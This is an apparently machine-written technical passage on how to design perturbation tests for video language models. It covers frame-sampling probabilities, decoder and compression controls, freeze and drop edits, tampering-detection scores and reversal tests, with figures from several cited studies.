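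Many programs treat a list of pictures differently from a video, which can distort tests that edit individual frames. In *Meta-Video*, Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B four frames per clip and got 64.4% on TempCompass from the video file and 69.4% from extracted JPEG pictures. At 128 frames, the video file scored higher, with 73.4% against 66.8%. They also traced a gap of about six points between two programs for running the model to the fact that one of them turned the video into separate images, which bypassed the merging of neighbouring frames. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) found almost no average difference on news videos between a standard set of frames with sound and each model's own video input, although results for single categories moved by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean and edited versions should therefore enter the model by the same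 route.

### Severity levels and written predictions

Applying an edit at several strengths shows whether its effect grows with severity. Thomas, Lim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Action Tell-Tales* to test two automatic scores for human movement in generated videos. They cut real clips into 32-frame windows and damaged them at severities from 0.1 to 1.0.

| Edit | Severity 0.1 | Severity 1.0 |
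|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 10% of the frames change places at random | All frames change places |
| Reverse | A segment with 10% of the frames runs backwards | The whole window runs backwards |
| Copy | The first frame replaces a stretch of 10% | The first frame fills the window |

For both scores, a higher value means worse movement. Both rose steadily with severity, except the second score on frozen clips. That score measures how much the model's internal representation changes from one frame to the next, and copied frames don't change, so a frozen clip counts as smooth. A tester can predict this before running anything, provided someone writes down which way the score should move. The steady rise elsewhere is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Thomas and colleagues had trained their model to separate real clips from shuffled, reversed and frozen ones.

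Severity expressed as a share of the clip isn't comparable between clips of different lengths. At 25 frames a second, 10% of a 32-frame window is about an eighth of a second, while 10% of a 60-second clip is six seconds. In a 16-frame input, 10% is one or two frames, and shuffling one frame does nothing. It is safer to record each edit's length in seconds, its share of the clip and the number of sampled frames it changed.

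*Temporal Preservation over Processing* (Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives an exact operation and an expected outcome for every edit. It studies detectors, models that receive a short clip and mark objects or body joints in its last frame. One detector stacks the frames like extra colour channels of a single picture, and the other, YOLO-3D, has filters that span several frames. The results below are for locating the joints of dairy cows in 20-frame clips, scored from 0 to 1. "Hiding" a frame means replacing it with the dataset's average colour.

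| Edit | Expected outcome | Stacked model | YOLO-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Hide the last frame | Severe loss if the model relies on that frame; YOLO-3D may recover from earlier ones | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| Hide the first 50% | Loss grows with the share hidden | 0.337 | 0.540 |
| Hide every second frame | Hurts models that follow motion, perhaps less than hiding the first half | 0.320 | 0.399 |
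| Shuffle all frames | Strong loss if the model uses the sequence | 0.483 | 0.560 |
| Shuffle all but the last | Little loss if the last frame dominates | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Replace every third frame with a copy of the one before | Hurts motion-sensitive models more | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Cut the resolution of the middle 60% to an eighth | Models that use motion may compensate | 0.943 | 0.372 |

The prediction for the hidden last frame held up well here but less well on surgical footage, where YOLO-3D fell from 0.868 to 0.344 and the stacked model from 0.852 to 0.088. Other predictions did badly. Copied frames hardly affected either model, and hiding every second frame was worse than hiding the first half in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. YOLO-3D collapsed when the middle of the clip was blurred, instead of compensating. The discussion of the results calls this collapse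 expected, because a model that reads across frames suffers when those frames are damaged. That explanation may be right, but no result could contradict the original prediction, which said only that the model "may" compensate. A tester would do better to write down a direction and a rough size, such as "at least ten points lower than on the clean clip", and to date the prediction before the first run.

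The exact parameters also matter, so a description such as "we hid half the frames" is not enough to repeat the test. In a clip with an even number of frames, hiding every second frame leaves the last one visible if the pattern starts at the first frame and hides it if the pattern starts at the second. The rule for copying frames starts at the third frame, so it overwrites the last frame of a 12-frame surgical clip but leaves the last frame of a 20-frame cow clip unchanged.

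### Matching the clean copy to the edited one

To edit a video, the tester has to decode it, change the frames and compress them again. An edited clip therefore differs from the untouched original in compression as well as in the edit, so the clean clip should be decoded and compressed again with the same settings. When *GOPAgen* (2026) compared two codecs, it used the same resolution, frame rate, group-of-pictures length, number of B-frames (frames that the codec predicts from both earlier and later ones) and CRF (a quality setting) for both.

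The same compression settings can still degrade clips by different amounts. A frozen stretch takes almost no data to encode, while a flickering one takes a lot, so at a fixed bitrate the flicker leaves less data for the rest of the clip. A constant-quality setting reduces this problem, and lossless compression removes it if the model's software can read the file.

It is unclear how much compression affects question answering. *CacheScope* (2026), a study of video generation, recomputed its quality scores from uncompressed output. In the worst case, compression had changed the difference between two matched conditions by 52%, although none of the study's 18 verdicts changed. In *HIMMEL* (2026), one video question-answering system scored between 63.46% and 63.52% on the Video-MME benchmark with four different codecs. Compression alone probably has little effect on answers to broad questions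 about content. When a test involves fine detail or small effects, the re-encoded clean clip is a low-effort way to avoid mistaking compression effects for those of the perturbation.

Decoding faults can do far more harm. With every other setting fixed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.4% on MVBench when Jahagirdar and colleagues decoded the files with the decord library, 59.2% with torchcodec and 49.1% with torchvision. If a tester's editing script used torchvision and the clean run used decord, the scores could differ by about ten points even without an edit. *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) warns that common software can decode AV1 files inconsistently or return empty frames, and therefore converted all its clips to H.264. Testers can check a decoder by comparing its output with a full decode by FFmpeg, a standard video tool. *Rethinking Video Storage for AI Training*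 (2026) did this for 100,000 frames, including first frames, last frames and frames requested out of order, and found every pixel identical.

The tester also has to decide what to do with the sound. If only the pictures are reversed, the model can still get the original order from the speech, while reversing the sound as well makes the edit obvious. Qu and colleagues point out that many questions in Video-MME and similar benchmarks depend heavily on sound, so a model that hears the track could answer them however the pictures are changed. It is simplest to remove the sound from both the original and the edited copy. If the test covers a whole product and the sound has to stay, an extra run with the original sound and blank pictures shows how well the model does from sound alone.

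An edit should preserve the clip's frame rate and total length unless the test is about length. Inserting a one-second freeze into a 60-second clip makes it 61 seconds long. If the model samples 16 frames, the interval between them grows from 3.75 to 3.81 seconds, so it receives slightly different frames throughout, even if the freeze falls between two of them. Holding a frame over one second of existing footage avoids this but loses that second of footage. When the tester shuffles frames after sampling, the time labels have to match the frames' new positions.

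### How often sampling catches a short edit

Suppose the software takes a frame every *s* seconds and the tester places an edit of length *L* at a random point. From the start of the edit, the wait until the next sampled frame is equally likely to be anything from zero to *s*. The edit is in the input only if that wait is shorter than *L*, so

P(at least one sampled frame falls in the edit) = L/s if L < s, and 1 if L ≥ s

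When 16 frames are sampled evenly from a 60-second clip, they are 3.75 seconds apart. A one-second edit placed at random therefore has a 1/3.75, or about 27%, chance of containing a sampled frame. Otherwise, no edited frame reaches the model.

| Stride | 0.25 s edit | 0.5 s edit | 1 s edit | 2 s edit | 4 s edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 s | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
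| 1.9 s | 13% | 27% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.75 s | 7% | 13% | 27% | 53% | 100% |
| 7.5 s | 3% | 7% | 13% | 27% | 53% |

Some software places the first and last sampled frames at the ends of the video. For 16 frames, this increases the stride to four seconds and slightly reduces the chance of sampling the one-second edit, to about 24%.

A model can therefore appear robust to an edit it never received. Let *p* be the probability above and *r* the true resist rate, counted only when the edit does arrive. If a missed edit never changes an answer, the tester will observe

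Observed resist rate = 1 − p(1 − r)

A model with a true resist rate of 40% would score 84% on the one-second edit at a stride of 3.75 seconds. An equally fragile model that samples once a second would score 40%. The first model would look more robust only because it samples less of the video and so often misses the edit. The formula can be solved for *r*, but the estimate is very noisy when *p* is small. It is better to place the edit over a moment that the software will sample, or to log which edits reached the model and score those separately.

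Edits to order need a stricter rule, because reversing a segment changes the order of the sampled frames only if the segment contains at least two of them. When the segment length *L* is between the stride *s* and 2*s*, the probability that it does is L/s − 1. At a stride of 3.75 seconds, a six-second reversal, 10% of the 60-second clip, always contains at least one sampled frame but contains two only 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the model receives one frame from a slightly different moment, and the order doesn't change.

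Splitting an edit into shorter pieces makes it more likely that sampling misses it entirely. At this stride, one 2.5-second freeze has a 67% chance of being sampled, while five half-second freezes placed independently have a 51% chance that at least one is sampled. Regular spacing is riskier, because a short edit that recurs every 3.75 seconds lands on either all the sampled frames or none.

None of this applies to software that picks frames by their content. Brkic and colleagues tested MaxInfo, a method that starts with 1,000 evenly spaced frames and keeps the set with the most varied information. Such a method would probably keep frames with a sudden flash or an inset and drop repeated frames from a freeze, and any of these edits could change which frames it keeps from the rest of the video. To test the model alone, the tester can run the frame selection on the clean clip and take frames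 from the same positions in the edited one.

### Saving the input and fixing the random choices

The surest check is to save the frames the model received in both runs and compare them. Lossy compression will make almost every frame differ slightly from its counterpart, so the comparison needs a threshold above the differences that compression alone causes. Brkic and colleagues published their selected frames with their code, so others can check the input without repeating the sampling.

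A setting in a configuration file doesn't prove what the model received. Jahagirdar and colleagues found that lmms_eval, a widely used evaluation program, offered a maximum number of frames that the underlying code didn't enforce. The right frames can also reach the model in the wrong form, such as separate images instead of a video. Saved frames wouldn't reveal this error, but the number of visual tokens would if the model merges frames in pairs, because it then uses about half as many tokens for a video. Some models also have a second input. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues exclude detectors such as YOWO from their method because these receive the target frame separately, so hiding it in the clip doesn't hide it from the model.

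With a closed service, the tester usually can't save the frames the model receives. The tester can instead make an extra copy of the clip, print a large code word over the edited stretch and ask the model to read it. If the model can't, the edit probably isn't reaching it either.

Random choices affect where the edit goes, how frames are shuffled and how the model generates its answer. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues fixed the seed (the number that starts a random number generator) for shuffling, and stored the edited clips so that both detectors received identical data. Saving the shuffled order is safer than saving only the seed, because another software version may produce a different order from the same seed.

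### Questions that need dense sampling

A tester also has to choose a stride short enough for the question. Qu and colleagues define a question's necessary sampling density as the lowest sampling rate that supplies enough information to answer it. For an hour-long video from a head-mounted camera, one frame a minute may be enough to list the places the wearer visited, but working out the order in which someone packed items at a checkout, at about a second per item, takes roughly one frame a second. If the model can't have received the evidence, a right answer on the clean clip was a guess or an inference from the surroundings, so it may well survive an edit.

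LSDBench is a benchmark of 1,304 multiple-choice questions on 400 videos that average 45 minutes. Each question concerns a sequence of quick actions within a stretch that averages about three minutes.

| Input | Frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | 30.2% |
| Relevant stretch, one frame every 10 seconds | 18 | 49.6% |
| Relevant stretch, one frame a second | 180 | 56.4% |
| Whole video, evenly spaced | 256 | 50.1% |
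| Whole video, evenly spaced | 768 | 52.5% |

The first 18 frames add 19 points and the next 162 add only seven, so for this model most of the gain doesn't depend on dense sampling. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 64.8% on the relevant stretch and 56.2% on the whole video, both at one frame a second, but it had helped to write the reference answers, which may have favoured it. LSDBench is a good source of candidate questions for short edits, but a tester should still run each question several times at both a high and a low sampling rate, and keep those that the model gets right only at the high rate. *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) similarly tested its whole question set with 1, 10 and 50 frames, and accuracy with the fewest frames was sometimes close to chance.

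### The control conditions

Each control below removes one rival explanation for the result.

| Control | What the model or viewer receives | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoded clean clip | The original pictures, compressed like the edited copy | Compression or decoding changed the answer |
| Question without video | The text alone | The wording or general knowledge gives the answer away |
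| Blank video | The usual number of frames, all in one flat colour | The model answers from the text once some video is attached |
| Same number of frames, no edit | Clean frames, as many as the edited clip supplies | A longer or shorter input changed the answer |
| Repeated clean runs | The same clean input several times | The answer varies by itself |
| Human viewers | The edited clip | The edit made the question unanswerable or changed its answer |

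The tester has to do the clean run themselves, because a published score can't serve as the baseline for an edited run on another machine. Jahagirdar and colleagues collected published Video-MME scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found a range of 19.5 points, far more than most perturbations could be expected to cause.

If a model can answer a question from the text alone, it will look robust to every video edit. To build its benchmark, *Meta-Video* replaced all frames with black ones and dropped every question that at least two of three models still answered correctly. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two will be right about 16% of the time, so this filter also removes some sound questions, which is acceptable for a perturbation test.

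A high score on a blank video is good evidence that a question doesn't need the pictures, but a low score may only reflect the strange input. When Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues hid every frame except the last in their dairy cow videos, the stacked model scored 0.000, though it had scored 0.809 with the last frame in place and the others shuffled. The last frame clearly held useful information, so the model more likely failed because a clip made almost entirely of flat colour was so unlike its training data.

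Matching the number of frames matters when an edit changes a clip's length. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TempCompass rose from 64.4% to 70.3% when the number of frames increased from four to eight, and fell slightly when it increased from 64 to 128. Slowing a clip can therefore raise or lower accuracy just by adding frames. VideoSTF includes a control for frame count.

Repeated clean runs are necessary even with fixed seeds. In Jahagirdar and colleagues' tests, Hugging Face's software gave identical scores each time, but vLLM, a faster alternative, did not, possibly because it groups requests differently from run to run. The overall scores moved by only 0.15 points on average, but more individual answers can change than this suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When *What Does the Model See?* re-ran 50 news videos with identical settings on the same graphics processor,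 the least stable models reproduced about 97% to 98% of their results. With such a model, a resist rate of 97% may mean that the edit had no effect, so the scoring statistics have to account for variation between identical runs.

Human viewers can watch the whole edited clip to confirm the right answer, as the three judges did for INFACT. Viewers can also be shown only the frames that the model received, to test whether the evidence survived sampling. If they can't answer from those frames, the model's failure doesn't show that it is fragile. The viewers' own consistency needs checking too. Thomas and colleagues showed each of their 246 raters 30 videos, including five repeats, and dropped 39 people whose ratings of the repeated videos were too inconsistent.

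## Repeating, freezing and dropping frames

Testers use words like "freeze", "repeat" and "drop" for several different edits. These edits affect the clip's length differently, and some destroy footage, so it's worth writing down the exact operation. The table applies each one to a clip of eight frames.

| Edit | Frames afterwards | Length | Fault or manipulation it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | | |
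| Insert two copies of frame 3 | 1 2 3 3 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Longer | A player stops to buffer, then resumes where it stopped |
| Hold frame 3 | 1 2 3 3 3 6 7 8 | Unchanged | A live stream freezes, then jumps ahead to the present |
| Replay frames 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 2 3 6 7 8 | Unchanged, or longer if nothing is overwritten | Someone loops surveillance footage to hide an event |
| Drop frames 4 and 5 | 1 2 3 6 7 8 | Shorter | A connection loses frames, or someone cuts out evidence |
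| Substitute frames 4 and 5 | 1 2 3 A B 6 7 8 | Unchanged | Someone splices in unrelated material |

*VQAThinker*, which trains a model to rate video quality, repeats frames to imitate lag and drops them to imitate frame loss. *MVTamperBench*, by Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024), is a benchmark of deliberately manipulated videos.

An insertion and a hold look the same while the picture is frozen, but a hold replaces the frames it covers, so the action has moved on when motion returns. After an insertion, the action continues from where it stopped. This difference can change the right answer. Suppose a clip shows someone skipping rope, with a jump every 0.4 seconds, and the question is how many jumps the clip shows. Inserting copies of a frame doesn't change the count. A one-second hold removes two or three jumps, and replaying a second without overwriting anything adds about as many.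 A question about the colour of the rope has the same answer in every case. With a hold or a drop, the tester has to check that the evidence for the answer isn't in the lost frames. An insertion avoids this problem but changes the answer to any question about how long something takes.

### What a freeze looks like after sampling

A person notices a one-second freeze because motion halts. A model that receives one frame every few seconds can't notice it that way. If the stride is *s* seconds and the same picture stays on screen for *F* seconds, starting at a random point, then

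P(at least two identical sampled frames) = 0 if F ≤ s, F/s − 1 if s < F < 2s, and 1 if F ≥ 2s

Sampling 16 frames from the 60-second clip gives a stride of 3.75 seconds. A freeze can produce two identical sampled frames only if it lasts longer than one stride, and it always does if it lasts at least 7.5 seconds. The table gives the chance of identical frames for other strides.

| Stride | 1.5 s freeze | 3 s freeze | 5 s freeze | 10 s freeze |
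|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 s | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 s | 0% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.75 s | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 7.5 s | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

A freeze shorter than the stride, the interval between sampled frames, gives the model at most one stale frame. At a stride of 3.75 seconds, a one-second freeze usually falls between two sampled frames. When a sampled frame does fall within the freeze, it shows the scene half a second earlier on average, and never more than one second earlier. Nothing in the input marks that frame as stale, and the next sampled frame comes from the right moment. An unchanged answer is therefore very little evidence of how the model handles stutter.

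Two identical frames don't prove that a video froze, because a fixed camera in an empty corridor also produces nearly identical frames. If the question is whether the video freezes, the clip needs continuous motion so that a viewer who sees only the sampled frames could tell a freeze from a quiet moment.

Dropping frames leaves even less evidence of the edit, because every remaining frame is genuine. If a tester cuts one second from the 60-second clip, the stride for 16 frames falls to 3.69 seconds, and the sampled frames on either side of the cut are 4.69 seconds apart in the original. Frames three seconds apart in long videos are about as dissimilar as frames from different videos, so the extra second will usually be impossible to detect. Dropping is a more serious test when the stride is short. At two frames a second, the same cut triples the gap between neighbouring frames, from 0.5 to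 1.5 seconds. The cut also matters at any stride if it removes the evidence for the answer, but then the question may have become unanswerable.

Substitution is easier to detect, at least when the new material comes from another video, because a single sampled frame can look out of place.

A tester who edits frames after sampling should work out the equivalent change to the video file. At a stride of 3.75 seconds, overwriting even one sampled frame with a copy of the previous one imitates a freeze of more than 3.75 seconds.

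### Edits that make a model repeat itself

Video LLMs sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrase when they describe a video. In a description of two puppies, one version of LLaVA-Video-7B placed them "in the corner, facing each other" five times. *VideoSTF*, first released in February 2026 and since revised, measures how often this happens before and after these small edits to the frames.

It covers ten models and 10,000 videos of up to three minutes, with frame budgets of 8, 16, 24 and 32. The edits apply to the frames after sampling:

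- Add copies one or two randomly chosen frames into random positions.
- Delete removes one or two frames.
- Replace overwrites one or two frames with others from the same clip.
- Reverse and shuffle reorder all the frames.

Adding frames here almost never places a copy next to its original, so the model receives a brief return to another moment in the clip rather than the freeze the name suggests.

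*VideoSTF* measures repetition in three ways. The repetition rate is the share of descriptions in which any run of five tokens occurs more than once. Repetition intensity is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier one:

Repetition intensity = 1 − (number of different tokens / total number of tokens)

If each word is one token, "the dog sits and the dog sleeps" has seven tokens, five of them distinct, so its intensity is 0.29. The sentence doesn't count towards the repetition rate because no run of five words recurs. The third measure is token entropy, which falls when a few distinct tokens make up most of the text.

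The repetition rate depends partly on length, since a longer description has more chances to repeat five tokens. It also varies widely between models: on unaltered videos, it was 8% to 13% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 65% to 72% for Molmo2-8B and 79% to 91% for the older ShareGPT4Video, depending on the frame budget. Averaged over all the edits, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose by 67% to 108% of its original value, but the absolute increase was modest because the original rate was low. With eight frames, it rose from 8% to about 17%.

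#### The control for frame count

Adding or deleting frames also changes how many frames the model receives, so *VideoSTF* compared the edited inputs with unedited ones that had the same number of evenly spaced frames. The comparison used 800 videos and two versions of LLaVA-Video-7B, the standard one and one trained only on video data.

| Input | Repetition rate, standard version | Repetition rate, video-only version |
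|---|---|---|
| 32 frames, unaltered | 8% | 61% |
| 32 frames plus 2 added copies | 18% | 55% |
| 34 frames, evenly spaced | 10% | 49% |
| 32 frames minus 2 deleted | 10% | 57% |
| 30 frames, evenly spaced | 14% | 61% |

With this control, both versions still repeated themselves more when two copied frames were added than with 34 genuine frames, by 8 and 6 points. With two frames deleted, both repeated themselves less than with 30 genuine frames. Without the control, a tester would have concluded that deleting two frames makes the standard version slightly more repetitive.

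The result for added frames is less reliable than it looks, though. In the video-only version, adding copies lowered the repetition rate from 61% to 55%. This counts as an increase only because the rate fell further, to 49%, in the control, which used 34 evenly spaced frames. Going from 32 to 34 evenly spaced frames therefore lowered the rate by 12 points, twice the 6-point effect attributed to the copies. The control also shows the model different moments of the video, while adding copies leaves the original 32 frames in place. A closer control would keep those 32 frames and add two others from the gaps between them.

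#### Why the edits have this effect

*VideoSTF* also reports that the standard version's repetition rate rose from 8% to 17% when two of 32 frames came from a different video. The rate stayed between 8% and 10% when the same two frames were instead blurry, noisy, heavily compressed or partly masked. Unrelated content seems to disturb the description more than poor picture quality does, at least in this one model.

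*VideoSTF* also links the rise in repetition to disrupted continuity between neighbouring frames. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.81, across eight edits, between the change in repetition and the change in how similar neighbouring frames are inside the vision encoder. The published values don't support this explanation. Shuffling reduced the similarity almost nine times as much as any other edit, and it was the only edit after which repetition fell. Without shuffling, the correlation is about −0.17. The positive correlation also contradicts the explanation, because it means that repetition tended to rise less when an edit disrupted neighbouring frames more.

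Freezing the whole clip doesn't cause repetition either. When all 16 frames were copies of one picture, Molmo2-8B's repetition rate was 27%, compared with 63% for 16 genuine frames. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 11% and 12%.

*VideoSTF* also treats the edits as an attack. It took videos that a model had described normally and tried up to 30 edited versions of each until one produced repetition. This worked on up to 98% of the videos, but the number of attempts accounts for much of that. If each edit has a 5% chance of triggering repetition and the attempts are independent, 30 attempts will succeed on about 79% of videos. The 98% figure is relevant to defending a service against deliberate misuse, but it is a poor estimate of how often a single stutter in a camera feed would cause repetition.

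A model that describes a video repetitively can still understand it. On unaltered clips, the standard version of LLaVA-Video-7B answered 86.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly when its description of the clip was normal and 83.6% when it was repetitive. The video-only version scored 84.7% and 84.9%. Because the rate of repetitive descriptions doesn't measure whether a stutter in the video changes a model's answers, a tester has to ask questions and compare the answers with and without the stutter.

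### Detecting that someone has tampered with the video

Agarwal and colleagues asked models directly whether a video had been altered. They made five altered copies of each of 3,487 MVBench videos, 17,435 clips in all. In each copy, one second in the middle of the video is missing, repeated, replaced by a second from another video, upside down or behind a black rectangle. The 45 models they tested are from the generation of Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

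This test measures only detection and leaves out MVBench's original questions. A model can fail to report a repeated second and still answer correctly about what happens in the clip, which is enough for many uses. It may also detect the repetition but still count the repeated action twice. A tester can measure both abilities by asking the original question and the question about tampering in separate runs on the same clip.

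The models could answer only "yes" or "no", and Agarwal and colleagues scored them by F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of altered clips that the model flags, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untouched videos it flags. Each altered clip has an untouched counterpart in the test, so a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.667.

| Model | Dropped second | Repeated second | Black rectangle |
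|---|---|---|---|
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.880 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.676 | 0.677 | 0.822 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.279 | 0.282 | 0.544 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Molmo-72B and two other models score exactly 0.667 on every edit, so they very probably always answered "yes". Agarwal and colleagues class them as moderate performers. 27 of the 45 models scored no higher than 0.667 overall. The models near zero almost always answered "no". Much of the spread in scores therefore reflects which answer the models tend to give.

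Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL-72B show the most believable pattern. Both were clearly better at detecting a black rectangle, which is visible in any frame sampled from the altered second, than at detecting a dropped or repeated second. Phi-3.5-Vision's scores on dropping and repetition are barely above those of a model that always answers "yes".

The high scores are harder to interpret. InternVL2.5-8B has the same F1 on all five edits, to three decimal places. It seems unlikely that a model would detect a missing second, which leaves no altered frame behind, exactly as often as a second of upside-down footage. When Agarwal and colleagues moved the altered second to a quarter or three quarters of the way through the video, the scores of all eight models in that comparison also stayed the same to within 0.001. The models may have been reacting to something that all the altered clips share, such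 as compression, if the altered clips went through an extra round of encoding and the originals did not. Testing the models on re-encoded copies of the original clips would show whether this is the cause.

Lengthening the edit from one second to three raised Qwen2-VL-7B's F1 from 0.009 to 0.257 and VILA1.5-40B's from 0.879 to 0.901. This may be because a longer edit is more likely to contain a sampled frame. Agarwal and colleagues chose one second partly because sampling could miss anything shorter. The videos range from about three seconds to more than 20, so a one-second edit alters a much larger share of some clips than of others.

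The wording mattered more than the length. The standard question lists corruption, blackouts and rotated, repeated or swapped frames as possible signs of tampering, but it doesn't mention missing frames. With a more general question about tampering, manipulation or inconsistency, F1 fell from 0.879 to 0.458 for VILA1.5-40B and from 0.721 to 0.151 for Aria, another open model. With equal numbers of altered and untouched clips, an F1 of 0.151 means that Aria flagged at most 16% of the altered ones, so it had mostly switched to answering "no". False alarms, which Agarwal and colleagues blame for the drops, therefore can't explain them. Reporting the shares of altered and clean clips that a model flags would have made this obvious, and is better than reporting F1 alone.

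### Saying when the stutter happens

Asking when a stutter occurs is a stricter test than asking whether the video has a fault, because a model can't score by always answering "yes". In *Scaling-up Perceptual Video Quality Assessment*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built questions about timing from user-made clips of three to 15 seconds. To make a stutter, they picked a random whole-second timestamp, removed the next second of video and filled the gap with duplicated frames. Each training clip has one to three stutters, and they discarded clips in which a person couldn't see the damage.

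Jia and colleagues' benchmark has one set of multiple-choice questions about faults they added and a second set, written by people, about faults already present in poor-quality videos. The results below are for the temporal questions, which concern when something goes wrong. Stutter is the only temporal fault they describe adding, so the first column of scores is probably mostly or entirely about stutter. The second column also covers other temporal problems and includes open-ended questions.

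| Model | Visual input | Added faults | Existing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 frame a second | 5.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1 frame a second | 7.5% | 43.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1 frame a second | 14.5% | 27.7% |
| InternVL2-40B | 1 frame a second | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1 frame a second | 37.0% | 45.9% |
| VQA²-Assistant | 1 frame a second, plus motion data from every frame | 60.0% | 50.5% |
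| Jia and colleagues' model | 1 frame a second, plus motion data from every frame | 85.5% | 46.3% |

The general models sampled one frame a second, which put them at a disadvantage on the added faults regardless of how well they could reason about time. At that rate, a one-second stutter covers about one sampled frame. The description of the edit doesn't make clear whether one picture stays still for the whole second or the previous second plays again. If the picture stays still, and both the stutter and the sampling fall on whole seconds, the sampled frame is only one thirtieth of a second out of date in a video with 30 frames a second, so the stutter is practically absent from the model's input. If the previous second plays again, the model receives two identical frames, which are at least some evidence of the stutter.

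Missing evidence alone would not explain why the two Qwen2.5-VL models scored only 5.5% and 7.5%, though, since guessing among four options would give 25%. They probably tended to choose a particular wrong answer, perhaps that nothing was wrong, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

The two specialised models, which both receive motion data computed from every frame, did far better on added faults. This suggests that dense input helps, but both had also been trained on questions about video quality, and Jia and colleagues' own model had been trained on stutters made in the same way. On faults already in the videos, that model scored almost the same as GPT-4o. Its ability to find artificial stutters may therefore not carry over to real ones, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

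A fairer comparison would test one model on the same clips at several sampling rates, with and without the stutter. If its accuracy rises only when the stride is short enough to include two identical frames, sparse sampling caused the errors at longer strides. If accuracy stays low even then, the model is receiving the repeated frames but failing to use them.

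## Reversing and reordering segments

Reversing a video or reordering its segments keeps nearly all of its frames but changes their sequence. If the right answer depends on that sequence, the model's answer should change too. These edits are therefore the most direct test of whether a model uses frame order, though some disrupt the order much more than others.

### What each edit leaves intact

The table uses a video of someone making tea. The video has three steps, with three frames each: filling the kettle (A), pouring the water (B) and taking out the teabag (C).

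| Edit | Frames afterwards | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 C1 C2 C3 | | |
| Reverse the whole clip | C3 C2 C1 B3 B2 B1 A3 A2 A1 | Which frames are neighbours | Direction of every movement, order of the steps |
| Reverse step B | A1 A2 A3 B3 B2 B1 C1 C2 C3 | Order of the steps | Direction of movement in B |
| Swap steps A and B | B1 B2 B3 A1 A2 A3 C1 C2 C3 | Movement within each step | Order of the steps |
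| Shuffle the frames | B3 A2 C1 A1 C3 B1 A3 C2 B2 | The frames themselves | Movement, order of the steps, most neighbours |

Reversing the whole clip is the only one of these edits that adds no visual jumps. Reversing or swapping steps within a clip creates jumps where segments meet. These look like ordinary cuts in edited footage, but can reveal the edit in a continuous recording.

Reversing a video with several steps reverses both the order of the steps and the movement within each one, so poured water flows back up into the kettle. If the model then gets the order wrong, the strange movement may be the cause. Swapping steps is a cleaner test for questions about the order of events because each step still looks normal. Reversal works better on a clip of a single movement.

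Questions about step order and movement direction also need different sampling. One frame from each step can be enough to tell which step came first, so step order suits a model with a small frame budget. Telling the direction of a movement usually takes at least two frames. If a door takes two seconds to open and a model receives one frame every 3.75 seconds, at most one frame shows the door moving, and the model has to infer the rest from frames in which the door is shut or open.

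A random shuffle leaves any two given frames in their original order half the time, which is a flaw in a test of temporal order. Suppose one sampled frame shows a cook adding salt, another shows the cook adding oil, and the question is which came first. The original answer is still correct in half of all shuffles, so a model that keeps it in those cases has made no mistake. Reversal always swaps the order of the two frames. Testers who prefer shuffling should check the new order of the frames that determine the answer, and discard or relabel items whose answer has not changed.

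### Which actions to reverse

Reversal works best on actions that become a different, equally ordinary action when played backward. Opening becomes closing, for example, so the new answer is clear and the footage still looks normal. Reversal can also change the direction label along with the verb, as when a hand pushing a cup from left to right appears to pull it from right to left.

A symmetrical action such as waving looks the same played forward or backward. A model should answer "waving" both times whether or not it can detect direction, so the clip can't test sensitivity to direction. It is still a good control, because if the model changes its answer when the clip is reversed, something other than direction caused the change.

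Irreversible events are a third case. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reversed clip in which a candle grows back, but the model describes the candle as melting. This may not be a clear failure, because a viewer could reasonably say that the clip shows a melting candle played backwards. The question has to specify whether it is about what appears on screen or the original event.

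Even for opening and closing, the last frame often reveals the answer. A clip of a fridge opening ends with an open fridge, and the reversed clip ends with a closed one. A model that looks only at the last frame would label both clips correctly without using the order of the frames. A tester can check for this by running the model on the last frame alone. Trimming the clips at random points in the swing also helps, because a half-open door fits both answers.

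### Does reversal produce the opposite answer?

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) examines how reversing a clip affects a classifier's prediction. It compares video encoders trained in different ways. The V-JEPA encoders learn by predicting the network's internal representation of hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels. VideoMAEv2 learns by reconstructing the missing pixels, and VideoPrism learns partly by matching videos to text. The researchers froze each encoder and trained the same small classifier on top of it, so any difference in sensitivity to direction should come mostly from the encoder.

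They combined two measurements into a score:

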